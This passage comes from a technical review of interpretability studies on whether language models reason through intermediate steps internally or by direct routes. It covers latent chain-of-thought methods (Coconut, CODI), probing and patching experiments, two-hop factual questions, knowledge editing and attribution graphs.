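The loss in this method covers only text, so it doesn't specify what the network should compute internally. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method that does. A teacher model writes out the steps, and a second network, the emulator, learns to predict the teacher's hidden states from the question alone. A student model then uses these predictions to answer. The paper compares this to people skipping explicit reasoning once they have thoroughly internalised a concept. With GPT-2 Small, the earlier method reached 97% accuracy on four-digit multiplication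 but only 10% on five-digit multiplication, where gradual removal reached 95%.

### Vectors in place of words

Once training has gradually removed the written steps, the model can compute only in its ordinary layers. Latent reasoning models keep the extra steps but represent them as internal vectors instead of words.

A standard language model converts its last hidden state into a word and uses that word as its next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed the hidden state back directly. Their method, Coconut, replaces written steps with these hidden states in stages. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), Coconut supervises only the answer, so training doesn't determine which step each hidden state represents. Hao and colleagues report that one hidden state can encode several possible next steps. The model could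 then explore several branches at once, as a breadth-first search does, instead of committing to one early.

*CODI* (2025) trains one model in two modes. As a teacher, the model writes out the steps and the answer. As a student, it produces a fixed number of vectors and then the answer. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The first scores the teacher's steps and answer, the second scores the student's answer, and the third, the distillation term, compares the hidden activations of the two modes at a single token just before the answer. The distillation term trains the student to reach the same state as a model that has just written out its reasoning, but doesn't constrain how the student gets there. *SIM-CoT* adds that constraint by supervising every latent step.

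### Multiplication without the working

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a model whose training had removed the written steps. They used Deng and colleagues' method to teach a two-layer transformer four-digit multiplication, and it reached 100% accuracy. When trained on questions and answers alone, the same network and a 12-layer version both stayed below 1%.

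To multiply two numbers column by column, number their digits $a_i$ and $b_j$ from the right, starting at zero. Column $k$ of the product has the running total

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the last term is the carry from the previous column. The digit to write down is the remainder of $\hat{c}_k$ after division by 10. For 12 × 34, the totals are 8, 10 and 4, which gives 408.

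In the successful network, each attention head in the first layer attended to one pair of digits at a time and stored information about their product at an earlier token position. Heads in the second layer then collected the products needed for the current column. A linear probe could read $\hat{c}_k$ much more accurately from this network than from the failed one. When Bai and colleagues changed a single input digit, the successful network's scores for the later output digits that depend on it changed too, while the failed network's scores did not reflect many of these dependencies.

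This is the best evidence that a network has learned to carry out the written steps internally, although probes and attention patterns don't prove that it uses the running total. Bai and colleagues also trained a network without written steps but added a loss that trained it to make the running total $\hat{c}_k$ readable, and it learned the task perfectly. The running total is therefore enough of a hint to make the task learnable, which makes it more plausible that the other network relies on it too.

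The network's internal steps differ from the written ones. The written steps for 12 × 34 multiply the whole of 12 by each digit of 34, which gives 48 and 360. The network multiplies single digits and adds the products by column. A researcher who had probed only for 48 might have found nothing and concluded that the network computed the answer directly.

In multiplication, too, a network is unlikely to learn a direct link from question to answer. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for a small network to memorise from the 808,000 examples in Deng and colleagues' training set. The network trained on answers alone quickly learned the product's first digit and last two digits, and later learned one more. Its error on the other four digits stopped falling, and it had found neither a chain of steps nor a shortcut for computing them.

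### Short chains keep their middle value

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* tests a small CODI model, with three layers and six latent vectors, on chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplies the current value by the next input, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by 50:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = (s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1) \bmod 50$$

With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the middle value $s_2$ is 13 and the answer $s_3$ is 16.

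The logit lens decoded the middle value from all six latent vectors, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. To test whether the model used this value, the researchers paired problems with the same last input but different middle values, and copied an activation from one problem into the other. Copying the activation at the marker that opens the latent phase changed the answer to that of the problem it came from in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 80.1% at the first latent vector and 71.5% at the second, but only 0.5% at the fifth.

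Both problems had the same last input, so the copied activation could have contained a finished answer instead of the middle value. Another experiment makes this unlikely for the latent vectors. The researchers corrupted the last input and then restored the correct activations at the latent vectors. This never recovered the right answer, although it should have helped if those vectors had contained the finished answer. Restoring the activation at the answer position after the second layer recovered the right answer every time.

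So the middle value travels through the latent vectors, while the last input reaches the answer position by a separate, copy-like route, and the final layers combine the two. The last input is like the word "capital", which a model can carry straight to the end of the prompt while it works out the state elsewhere. This route is not a shortcut past "Texas", because the middle value doesn't depend on the last input, so that input has no mediated route for the network to skip.

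The answer position reads the middle value mostly from the early vectors. When the researchers blocked its attention to the whole latent phase, accuracy on problems the model had solved fell from 100% to 3.8%. Allowing access to only the second vector brought accuracy back to 97%, while allowing access to only the sixth brought it to 28%. Late swaps may have had no effect, even though the middle value was still readable there, because the answer position could still read the original value from the earlier vectors.

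Three-step chains worked in much the same way. Both middle values were readable in most training runs, but in some runs only the later one was readable.

### Long chains lose their early values

In chains of four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values remained readable. In a five-step chain, $s_4$ appeared in the early latent vectors and $s_5$ in the later ones, but $s_2$ and $s_3$ were absent. The pattern held for chains of 31 steps. Adding layers, or raising the number of latent vectors to 20, did not reliably bring back the missing values.

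The arithmetic encourages this because some steps destroy information. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so many starting values give the same result. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge values like this. The answer to a long chain therefore often depends much more on the last few inputs than on the earlier ones. If the modulus is prime, no multiplier merges values, so every input still affects the answer.

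The model did much worse with prime moduli. The table shows the accuracy of three-layer models trained in different ways, over chains of all lengths up to 31 steps.

| Modulus | Written steps | CODI | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 100% | 91% | 46% |
| 50 | 100% | 44% | 26% |
| 49 | 100% | 20% | 9% |
| 46 | 94% | 17% | 6% |
| 47 (prime) | 91% | 8% | 2% |
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 9% | 5% |

The numbers 46 and 49 fit the explanation even though they aren't prime. Modulo 49, only 6 of the 48 multipliers merge any values. Modulo 46, about half the multipliers do, but all except one of those merge values only in pairs, so most of the information is kept.

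The researchers then replaced the arithmetic with fixed lookup tables on 50 states, which let them choose how many of the tables mapped different states to the same state. When all the tables did this, every intermediate value appeared in the model in five-step chains. When only some did, mostly the last intermediate value appeared, and when none did, no chain appeared. The point at which the chain breaks down therefore depends on the task as well as the number of steps.

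For the tasks that merge values, this looks like compression, though an unreadable $s_2$ doesn't show that the network skipped it. A correct $s_5$ has to reflect the earlier inputs whenever the later steps preserve them, so the network must combine those inputs somehow. It may use a format that the probes missed, or group the steps differently, as in the multiplication network. With prime moduli, the values are missing but accuracy is below 10%, so the network failed to learn the task and gives no evidence of a working direct link.

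Learning to write the steps shaped what the model did silently. The late values stayed readable when only the distillation term was dropped, but disappeared when the researchers also stopped training the model to write the steps. The two modes share their weights, so training the written mode can influence the silent one even without a loss term that matches their activations. Written steps aren't always necessary for a chain to form. A three-layer transformer trained only on answers showed the successive values of a five-step chain at successive input positions, but a five-layer version showed almost none of them.

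### Latent steps that the answer does not need

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested Coconut and CODI in pretrained models of three sizes, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-4B. They set one of the six latent vectors to zero and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K arithmetic problems, 10% to 20% of answers changed in several of the models, and sometimes more. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, mostly fewer than 10% changed. They also stopped the latent phase early. After the first few vectors, a model could already answer most of the commonsense questions it was able to solve, while its arithmetic often continued to improve up to the sixth.

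They also zeroed one step and measured how this changed the predictions they read out at each later step. In models that wrote their reasoning, at least 60% of this influence went to the next step. In latent models, much more of it skipped steps, and in Coconut the early vectors often had their strongest effect on the last one.

A vector that passes "Texas" straight to a much later vector is still part of a mediated route, although such skip links resemble shortcuts. Zeroing a vector can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Li and colleagues tried five alternatives to zeroing on one model, including average vectors and random noise, and found similar differences between the steps.

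Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, checked whether patterns that researchers had seen in latent reasoning models occur only in those models. They trained versions of GPT-2 Small on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a task that requires following links between categories in a graph. One control went through the same training stages as Coconut, but with learned filler tokens in place of the hidden states that Coconut feeds back. Another kept the feedback but drew each training example from a different stage with a probability of 30%.

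On the graph task, Coconut gave more probability to the categories that led to the target with each latent step, as expected of a breadth-first search. The model with filler tokens showed the same pattern without feeding hidden states back, and the model with mixed stages showed the opposite pattern although it did feed them back. On arithmetic, the filler tokens decoded to correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's vectors. So neither the rise in probability nor the decoding of correct intermediate results is good evidence that feeding hidden states back produces step-by-step reasoning.

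Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent steps when testing the trained models, with these effects on accuracy:

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

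On the graph task, Coconut and CODI barely needed their latent steps. This is the closest these experiments come to a direct link, but the link is direct only in that it skips the latent vectors. The network may still follow the graph one category at a time in its ordinary layers while it processes the question, and removing the latent vectors doesn't rule this out.

The arithmetic results suggest the opposite, since Coconut lost most of its accuracy. Patching supports this too: when Aswal and colleagues ran the models on a different problem but restored the original latent vectors, the output moved back towards the original answer. For Coconut and CODI, restoring all the vectors together worked better than any other patch. The version trained with mixed stages improved without its latent steps, nearly reaching the 41.9% accuracy of a model that writes its reasoning. Its mixed training may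 have left it able to write the steps out, in which case the older pathway had survived.

Even on the graph task, the vectors could still influence the answers. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in them to which the loss was most sensitive and amplified these by up to 100 times. In Coconut and the filler-token model, this changed more answers than amplifying random directions did. So vectors can influence a model's answer even when the model doesn't need them to reach it, though such extreme amplification is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

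Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, measured how the latent vectors moved on 8,792 GSM8K problems. If $z_t$ is the vector at step $t$, they compared the lengths of successive moves:

$$\lambda(t) = \log \frac{\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert}{\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert}$$

This measure is negative when the movement slows down and positive when it speeds up. It was negative throughout for CODI, which the researchers interpret as the model settling on one line of reasoning. For Coconut, it rose sharply above zero at the third step, which they interpret as the model branching out. The rise disappeared in a version trained with *SIM-CoT*, which uses an extra decoder during training to tie each vector to a written step.

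However, the movement of the vectors cannot distinguish the three outcomes, because it could slow down whether the vectors contain every intermediate value, only the last one, or none. Duraipandian and colleagues note that linking these dynamics to reasoning would require further causal tests.

### Chess networks trained on search

In chess, the explicit steps are a program's search through possible continuations instead of written text. A network can learn from the search's results and then choose moves without searching.

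In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on positions from 10 million games to predict how Stockfish 16, a strong chess engine that uses search, would evaluate each legal move. By playing the move with the best predicted evaluation, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess. The training labels gave the value of each move but not the continuations behind it, so the training resembles learning from answers alone. The rating measures playing strength and doesn't establish whether the network considers later moves.

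Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for later moves inside the network used by Leela Chess Zero. Leela combines a search with a network that learns to match the moves the search prefers, and they studied the network without the search. They replaced its activations, one square at a time, with activations from a slightly altered position. In certain positions, the square the player would move to on their following turn had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. A simple probe also predicted that following move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

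At least part of the chain therefore moved inside this network. Much of the search must have been lost or compressed, because a search can examine many thousands of positions, while the network has a fixed number of layers. The experiments also used puzzles chosen because they require looking ahead, so the results don't show whether the network goes straight from a pattern on the board to a move in more familiar positions.

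## Two-step questions in pretrained models

Researchers can't control what a pretrained model was trained on, but they can choose questions for which the training text is unlikely to contain a passage that directly links the first term to the answer. If the model answers such a question correctly, it has probably combined two facts.

### Questions whose two ends never appear together

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions. One type asks for the national anthem of the country that contains a given university. Another asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born. Each fact is well known on its own, but few texts are likely to mention the university and the anthem together. Most companies don't publish their training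 text, so the researchers searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections. They dropped every question whose first term and answer appeared in the same document.

A model can also guess, since "United States" is often right when a question asks for a country. The researchers therefore repeated each question without the specific name, for example by asking which country held the Summer Olympics in the birth year of an unnamed person. If a model got this version right too, they excluded the question for that model. They also excluded answers that stated the middle step first. Of the remaining questions for which a model knew both single facts, they reported the share that it answered correctly:

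| Middle term | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low because 96% of the questions left after filtering have a year as their intermediate answer. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it wrote out its steps, so it could recall the facts and combine them in writing. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may score higher.

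The country result is good evidence that a pretrained model can combine facts it has not seen together, although it rests on at most 166 questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about countries together or combines them. The experiments on small transformers suggest a related reason. Those networks could use a fact as a second step only if it had served as one in training, and facts about countries probably serve as second steps in text more often than facts about years do.

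Passing the filter is stronger evidence that a model hasn't memorised the pair than that it doesn't use a direct route. In the simplified model that Lin and colleagues analysed, a link from "Dallas" to "Austin" formed although no training example contained both, because training gave the city and its state similar internal vectors. A link from a university to its country's anthem could form in the same way. Even when a question fails the filter because "Dallas" and "Austin" appeared together in many training sentences, the model may still reach "Austin" through "Texas".

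For comparison, the researchers made a second set with almost the same mix of question types but without the filter, and they did not exclude guesses or written steps. Scores on this set were about three times as high on average. The guesses and written steps may explain some of the difference. Pairs that appear together are also probably more famous, and models may be better at combining facts about famous people and places. The threefold gap therefore doesn't measure what share of the answers came from direct routes.

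It does suggest caution about older benchmarks. In Compositional Celebrities, a set of questions about famous people, 85% of the pairs appeared together at least once in Dolma, a public training corpus. These included the pairs for all 468 questions that asked for the capital of a celebrity's country, which closely resemble the Dallas question.

Yang and colleagues also tested 557 training snapshots of OLMo 7B, an open model. They found 110 two-hop questions for which the model could recall both single facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered only 13 of them correctly at any point, and in 12 of these cases it learned the single facts first. Because the training data are public, the researchers could confirm that the first term and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence.

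So two-step answers can emerge during ordinary pretraining, though rarely in a model of this size. The experiment can't show whether a direct route later replaces the two-step one, because the researchers chose questions for which the training text offers no way to learn a direct route. Testing for this replacement would require questions whose first and last terms often appear together in the text, and an intervention on the middle term in each training snapshot.

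### Right answers with a missing fact

A model sometimes answers a two-hop question correctly but gets one of the facts it depends on wrong. Liu and colleagues define shortcuts by this pattern, though they don't report how often it occurs. They also cite an earlier experiment in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers removed the first fact.

When a model fails to name the state that contains Dallas but still gives Austin as that state's capital, a direct link from Dallas to Austin is one natural explanation. Alternatively, the model may have stored the fact that Dallas is in Texas but fail to produce it for that wording of the single-step question, or it may have defaulted to a common answer. A wrong intermediate answer can also lead to the right final one, as when a model places a German town in Austria and correctly names its continent as Europe.

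The test also misses the cases that matter most for comparison with habits, in which a model has learned both facts but still answers through a direct route. Similarly, a person can know why they take a certain road and still take it without thinking about the reason. Researchers have to look inside the model to find these cases.

### Films and antonyms

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the intermediate answer in 18 two-step tasks. One task goes from a word to its antonym and then to the antonym's Spanish translation, such as from "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico". Another goes from a film to its director and then to the director's birth year, such as from *Cape Fear* to Martin Scorsese to 1942. Others cover arithmetic, landmarks and capitals, products and chief executives, and colour codes.

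Each prompt gave ten pairs of inputs and final answers, followed by a new input, so the model had to infer the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out instructions because naming the two steps might push the model towards computing them one at a time. Their results may therefore show more direct computation than ordinary questions would.

They first measured how often models knew both steps but failed to combine them. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the failure rate ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. On four of the tasks, the rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. Writing out reasoning also helped in some cases. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in text before it answers, had a failure rate of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

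To study the successful answers, they applied the logit lens to the 3-billion-parameter model at every layer and at each position from the input to the point where the answer begins. They scored each prompt by the best rank that a middle term reached anywhere:

$$\text{score} = \max_{\ell} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_\ell(z)}$$

Here $z$ is the middle term, and its rank at layer $\ell$ is its best rank across these positions. A score of 1 means the middle term ranked first in the whole vocabulary at some layer, and a score below 0.1 means it never reached the top ten. Some tasks have two possible middle terms, because a model can translate a word before or after finding its antonym. For these tasks, the score covers both.

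In the antonym task, the English antonym ranked high in the middle layers before the Spanish word overtook it. In the film task, the director's name never appeared, although the model gave the right birth year. The difference didn't depend simply on the type of task, since adding 10 to a number and doubling the result left a different trace from adding 100 and doubling.

In 82% of prompts, the score was either below 0.1, meaning the middle term stayed out of the top ten, or at least 0.5, meaning it ranked first or second. Nearly all antonym prompts scored at least 0.5 and nearly all film prompts scored below 0.1, while the scores for adding 100 and doubling were more spread out. Four other models showed a similar division.

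Accuracy across tasks was only weakly related to whether a middle term was present ($r^2 = 0.22$). When the researchers pooled all the tasks, correct answers showed a clearer middle term than wrong ones, but the difference largely disappeared within individual tasks. They attribute the pooled difference to the mix of tasks in each group.

### A fixed step through the embedding space

Khandelwal and Pavlick then asked why some tasks leave a trace of the middle term and others don't. A language model represents each input token as a vector, called its embedding, and the unembedding matrix holds another vector for each possible output token. If one fixed vector $t$ leads from almost every input $x$ to its final answer $y$, then

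$$u(y) \approx e(x) + t$$

where $e(x)$ is the average embedding of the input's tokens and $u(y)$ is the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. A model could in principle perform such a task by adding $t$, with no need for a middle step.

The researchers estimated $t$ from 100 examples of each task and checked how closely it predicted the answer vectors for the remaining examples. The better the prediction, the weaker the trace of the middle term ($r^2 = 0.65$). The average $r^2$ over five models was 0.66. When a more flexible linear map replaced the fixed step, the relationship was weaker, with an average $r^2$ of 0.53.

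The evidence for this relationship comes from only 12 tasks, because the model solved too few examples of the other six. Three of the 12 are far from independent, since they differ only in whether the antonym is translated into Spanish, German or French. The fit may also depend on how similar a task's answers are. Llama 3 splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of 1942 is "194". A vector that moves every film close to "194" and "195" would predict the answer vectors well without distinguishing one director from another.

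The geometry fits the earlier finding that training can build a direct link from regularities in the data, but it doesn't show that the model adds such a vector when it answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick leave open which mapping the layers compute.

### When the middle term can't be read

The logit lens detected no director in the film result, which suggests that the model went straight from film to birth year. But the model may still have identified the director, because a network can use information that a decoder misses. The multiplication network did this when it added its products by column instead of following the written steps.

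This is a particular concern for films. The logit lens ranks single tokens, so the researchers represented each middle term by its first token. An antonym such as "authentic" is often a single token, but a director's name takes several. The model may represent Scorsese as a person without being about to output "Martin", and the lens would then miss that representation.

Another difficulty is that the analysis stops at "194", the first token of the answer, before the model adds the "2". A film's period is a good clue to the decade of its director's birth, so the model may not need to identify the director to produce that first token. It could then identify him while working out the last digit, which the analysis doesn't cover.

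As a check, Khandelwal and Pavlick used a second decoder that copies an activation into a prompt of repeated words and records the model's next-word prediction. Its results were broadly similar, but the link with embedding geometry fell to $r^2 = 0.30$. This decoder also reads single tokens, so it has the same difficulty with names.

They also tried activation patching between tasks that share a first step. For example, they took an activation from a prompt that asks for the German translation of one word's antonym and inserted it into a prompt that asks for the Spanish translation of another word's antonym. If the activation holds the first word's antonym, the patched model should favour the Spanish translation of that antonym, which neither prompt asks for. That translation's score rose by 0.20 on their scale, while the original answer's score fell by 0.95. The score of the German answer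 to the first prompt also rose, by 0.24, so the activation had carried more than the antonym.

This is causal evidence for a mediated route in the antonym tasks. The effects were smaller in tasks about companies, but larger there for prompts with a readable middle term than for prompts without one, which supports the division into two kinds of processing.

However, the researchers used the logit lens to decide where to patch. They took each activation from the place where its middle term was easiest to read and inserted it at a layer and position typical of prompts with readable middle terms. The patch would also have little effect on the other prompts if they hold the middle term at a different place or in a different format. The researchers could not include the film task because no other task on the list begins with a film's director.

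The evidence for a mediated route is therefore good in the antonym tasks, but a direct route is only one plausible explanation for the film task. A stronger test would give the model two films with different directors and swap its representations of the directors, using a decoder that can read whole names. If none of these swaps changed the model's answer to the other director's birth year, the case for a direct route would be much stronger.

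### Editing a fact and keeping the old answer

Knowledge editing, which adjusts a model's weights so that it outputs a new fact, can test for a direct route without requiring anyone to read the middle term. If an edited model outputs that France will host the next Olympic Games but still answers "Asia" when asked for the host continent, it may have a stored link from the Games to the continent. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this as its main example. The test resembles outcome devaluation, with the edited fact in place of the devalued food.

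They tested two older models, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, on 3,000 chains of two to four facts. After each edit, they checked that the model could answer every single-step question with the new facts, then asked the multi-step question in three wordings. In 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the editing method, the model gave the old answer to at least one wording. It gave the old answer to all three in 9% to 12% of cases.

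The first and last terms of these chains tended to appear together more often in Wikipedia, which supports the idea of a stored link. For example, one question asks where the company that makes Fanta has its headquarters, and the answer is Atlanta. "Fanta" and "Atlanta" occurred together 25,834 times, so a model has many chances to associate them without learning anything about the manufacturer.

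A mediated route could produce the same failures. In the transformers trained from scratch, the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers needed their own copy of the second. If pretrained models also store two copies, an edit might correct the copy used for the single-step question and miss the copy used for the second step. The model would then reach the right middle term but still retrieve the old answer. This explanation applies mainly to edits of later facts in a chain. In the Olympic example the edited fact comes first, so the persistence of "Asia" is better evidence of a direct link.

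Ju and colleagues also tried to find the neurons responsible. They used a method that raises one neuron from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ in 20 steps and adds up how sensitive the probability $P$ of the answer is to that neuron along the way:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \frac{\bar w}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

The researchers counted neurons above a threshold as important for a question. They expected a model that answered multi-step questions by combining single facts to use many of the same neurons as it did for the single-step questions. In GPT-J, the overlap was only about 3%. It was lower for pairs that often appear together (2.9% against 3.4%) and higher when the model wrote out its steps. These differences are in the expected direction but small. We also can't infer much about shortcuts from the low overlap, because it stayed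 below 4% even when the model wrote out its steps.

Setting the important neurons to zero gave a more direct test. The researchers did this for chains whose two ends appeared together more than ten times. The figures give the share of chains for which at least one of the three wordings produced the result:

| Model and editing method | Old answer, before | Old answer, after | Correct new answer, before | Correct new answer, after |
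|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.8% | 25.4% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.8% | 17.5% | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.9% | 22.1% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| LLaMA-2, MEND | 31.1% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 32.1% | 25.4% | 17.7% | 19.2% |
| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 29.3% | 22.1% | 17.5% | 20.1% |

In LLaMA-2 the old answer became clearly less common, but the correct new answer gained at most about 3 percentage points. If the neurons formed a direct route that blocked a working mediated one, we would expect correct answers to replace more of the lost old ones. A neuron would also count as important under this method if it simply helped to output "Asia", whatever route led to that answer. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the neurons form a shortcut, although Pan and colleagues call them "shortcut neurons".

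### Answers that appear before the steps

If a model works through a chain in order, each middle term should become readable before the terms that depend on it. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using questions of two to four steps that the models answered correctly. They used Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a second prompt and has the model generate text from it. Their second prompt contained short descriptions of things such as Syria and Samsung, followed by a placeholder for the copied activation. The model then described whatever the activation represented, and its description could include a full name.

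On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last word of the question by layer 4.2 on average. The first middle term became readable later, by layer 5.6 on average, at the subject, which is the question's starting term. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. Two-step questions showed the expected order on average, with the middle term readable by layer 4.6 and the answer by layer 10.1.

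Individual questions varied considerably around these averages. Among questions where both the answer and the first middle term were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-step cases, 46% of three-step cases and 70% of four-step cases.

If an answer is readable before the middle term, this suggests a route that bypasses the middle term, but early readings are unreliable. A description generated from a layer 4 activation is often close to random and can include a common country or city by chance. The researchers filtered out descriptions unrelated to the question and still saw answers appear before middle terms in longer chains. But the final answers may be more common words than the middle terms, which would give them more chances to appear early. An early trace of "Austin" may also have little effect on the final output.

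Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with a model in which several routes contribute to the answer:

$$P(\text{answer}) \approx h\,p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n + d\,q + \dots$$

Here $h$ is the probability that the model takes a hop-by-hop route, which succeeds only if all $n$ steps do, and $p_i$ is the probability that step $i$ succeeds. $d$ is the probability that the model uses direct recall, and $q$ is the probability that direct recall gives the right answer. The dots stand for all other routes.

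If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, the product in the formula is 0.81 for two steps and 0.66 for four. Direct recall doesn't require each step to succeed, so its share of the correct answers could grow as chains get longer. This agrees with the increase in inversion. But Liu and colleagues assume the split and don't estimate the probability of either route. A network also runs all its routes together instead of selecting one, so their shares of the answer may not be well defined.

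A patching experiment by Liu and colleagues provides some causal evidence. In GPT-J, disturbing early-layer activations at the last few words lowered the probability of the correct answer more than disturbing those at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3, disturbing the subject had the larger effect. They interpret the early signal at the last words as something like an intuition, which weaker models rely on more heavily. The experiment shows that information about the subject can reach the end of the question in early layers and affect the answer. It does not show whether later layers at that position then compute the bridge entity, so this route may bypass the subject's position but still include the bridge entity.

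### The graph for Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues studied the Dallas prompt with an attribution graph, which represents the computation behind one answer as a network of interpretable parts. To make one, researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It has many features, each of which reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and later ones. Training makes the substitute reproduce the original MLP outputs while keeping only a few features active at a time. Researchers then label the features by looking at the text that activates them, such as passages about Texas.

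For a given prompt, they run the model and record which features are active. They add correction terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, and they hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers at their recorded values. With these fixed, each feature's input $h_t$ is a simple sum, apart from a constant:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly it feeds into feature $t$ on this prompt. Each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ becomes a link in the graph. Input words and correction terms have links too. The researchers discard links and features that contribute little to the answer, and group features with related meanings by hand.

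In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Dallas" activates a group of features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups feed features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also links "Dallas" to the Austin features by a route that skips the Texas group. The conclusion that the model uses both routes at once is based on these links.

The swap to California changed the answer, which adds to the graph's evidence for the Texas route. In further swaps, features for Georgia led to "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire led to "Constantinople". Later features evidently work with quite different middle terms and retrieve a capital for each. Swaps in J-space, the part of a model's activations that holds concepts it is ready to put into words, apply the same idea but find the middle term differently.

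"Dallas" remained in the prompt during these swaps, so the direct link presumably still favoured "Austin". The mediated route overcame it, but only at the strength the researchers chose for the new features, which had to be higher for some swaps than for others. If a swap works only when the new features are much stronger than normal, the direct route could still be important in an undisturbed run.

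The direct link has less support. It is an estimate from the substitute model for a single prompt, and it counts as direct because it skips the features the researchers labelled "Texas". Attention heads might carry information about the state along the same link, and the correction terms might also contain some. The graph therefore makes a direct route likely in this model, but it doesn't show that the model would still answer "Austin" if the Texas route were unavailable.

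### Whether a direct answer is a sham

Researchers disagree about what direct answers mean. Pan and colleagues call much of language models' apparent reasoning "illusory", citing the threefold drop that Yang and colleagues found. They also report that models internally bypass the middle term on questions prone to shortcuts. The experiment behind this claim compared questions whose middle term is a country with questions whose middle term is a year, and detected the middle term more often for countries. This supports a link between a readable middle term and success, but the experiment didn't compare questions with and without a likely shortcut.

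The criticism is fair when a benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can combine facts, because a model that has memorised the answers would score well and then fail on new combinations. Ju and colleagues take the old answers that models still give after an edit as a sign that the models skip multi-step reasoning.

Khandelwal and Pavlick take a more favourable view of direct computation. They suggest that a model may perform a mapping as a basic operation if it has learned a good representation of that mapping, and compose smaller operations only if it hasn't. On this view, a stored link from a film to its director's birth year is as legitimate as one from the film to its director.

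The number of steps also depends on how someone divides up the facts. Wikidata, the source of many of these questions, has separate entries for a university's location and a country's anthem. If a database listed the national anthem for each university, the same question would have only one step.

Neither view settles how well the two routes work. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that accuracy in their tasks was only weakly related to whether a middle term was present, so direct answers weren't consistently worse. They expect mediated computation to generalise better to new combinations, but didn't test this. The practical difference is clearest when facts change. A direct link from Dallas to Austin is unlikely to go out of date, but one from a product to its maker's chief executive will be wrong as soon as the company appoints someone new, even if the model has learned the new name.

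## Tasks that do and do not use reportable intermediate concepts

A model may need the concept "Texas" for one task and not for another, even when both depend on where Dallas is. It has to produce the word to say which state Dallas is in, but it may continue a story set in Dallas with fitting words without representing the state in any form it could name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tests for such differences in Anthropic's Claude models by finding concepts that a model could put into words, altering them during a run, and recording which answers change.

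### A lens built from causal effects

Unlike the logit lens, which assumes that middle layers already use the output layer's format, the Jacobian lens first estimates how a change in a middle layer affects the final one. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each number of the final activation for a small change in each number of $h_{\ell,t}$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 passages of text, over all positions $t$, and over the same and all later positions $t'$:

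$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

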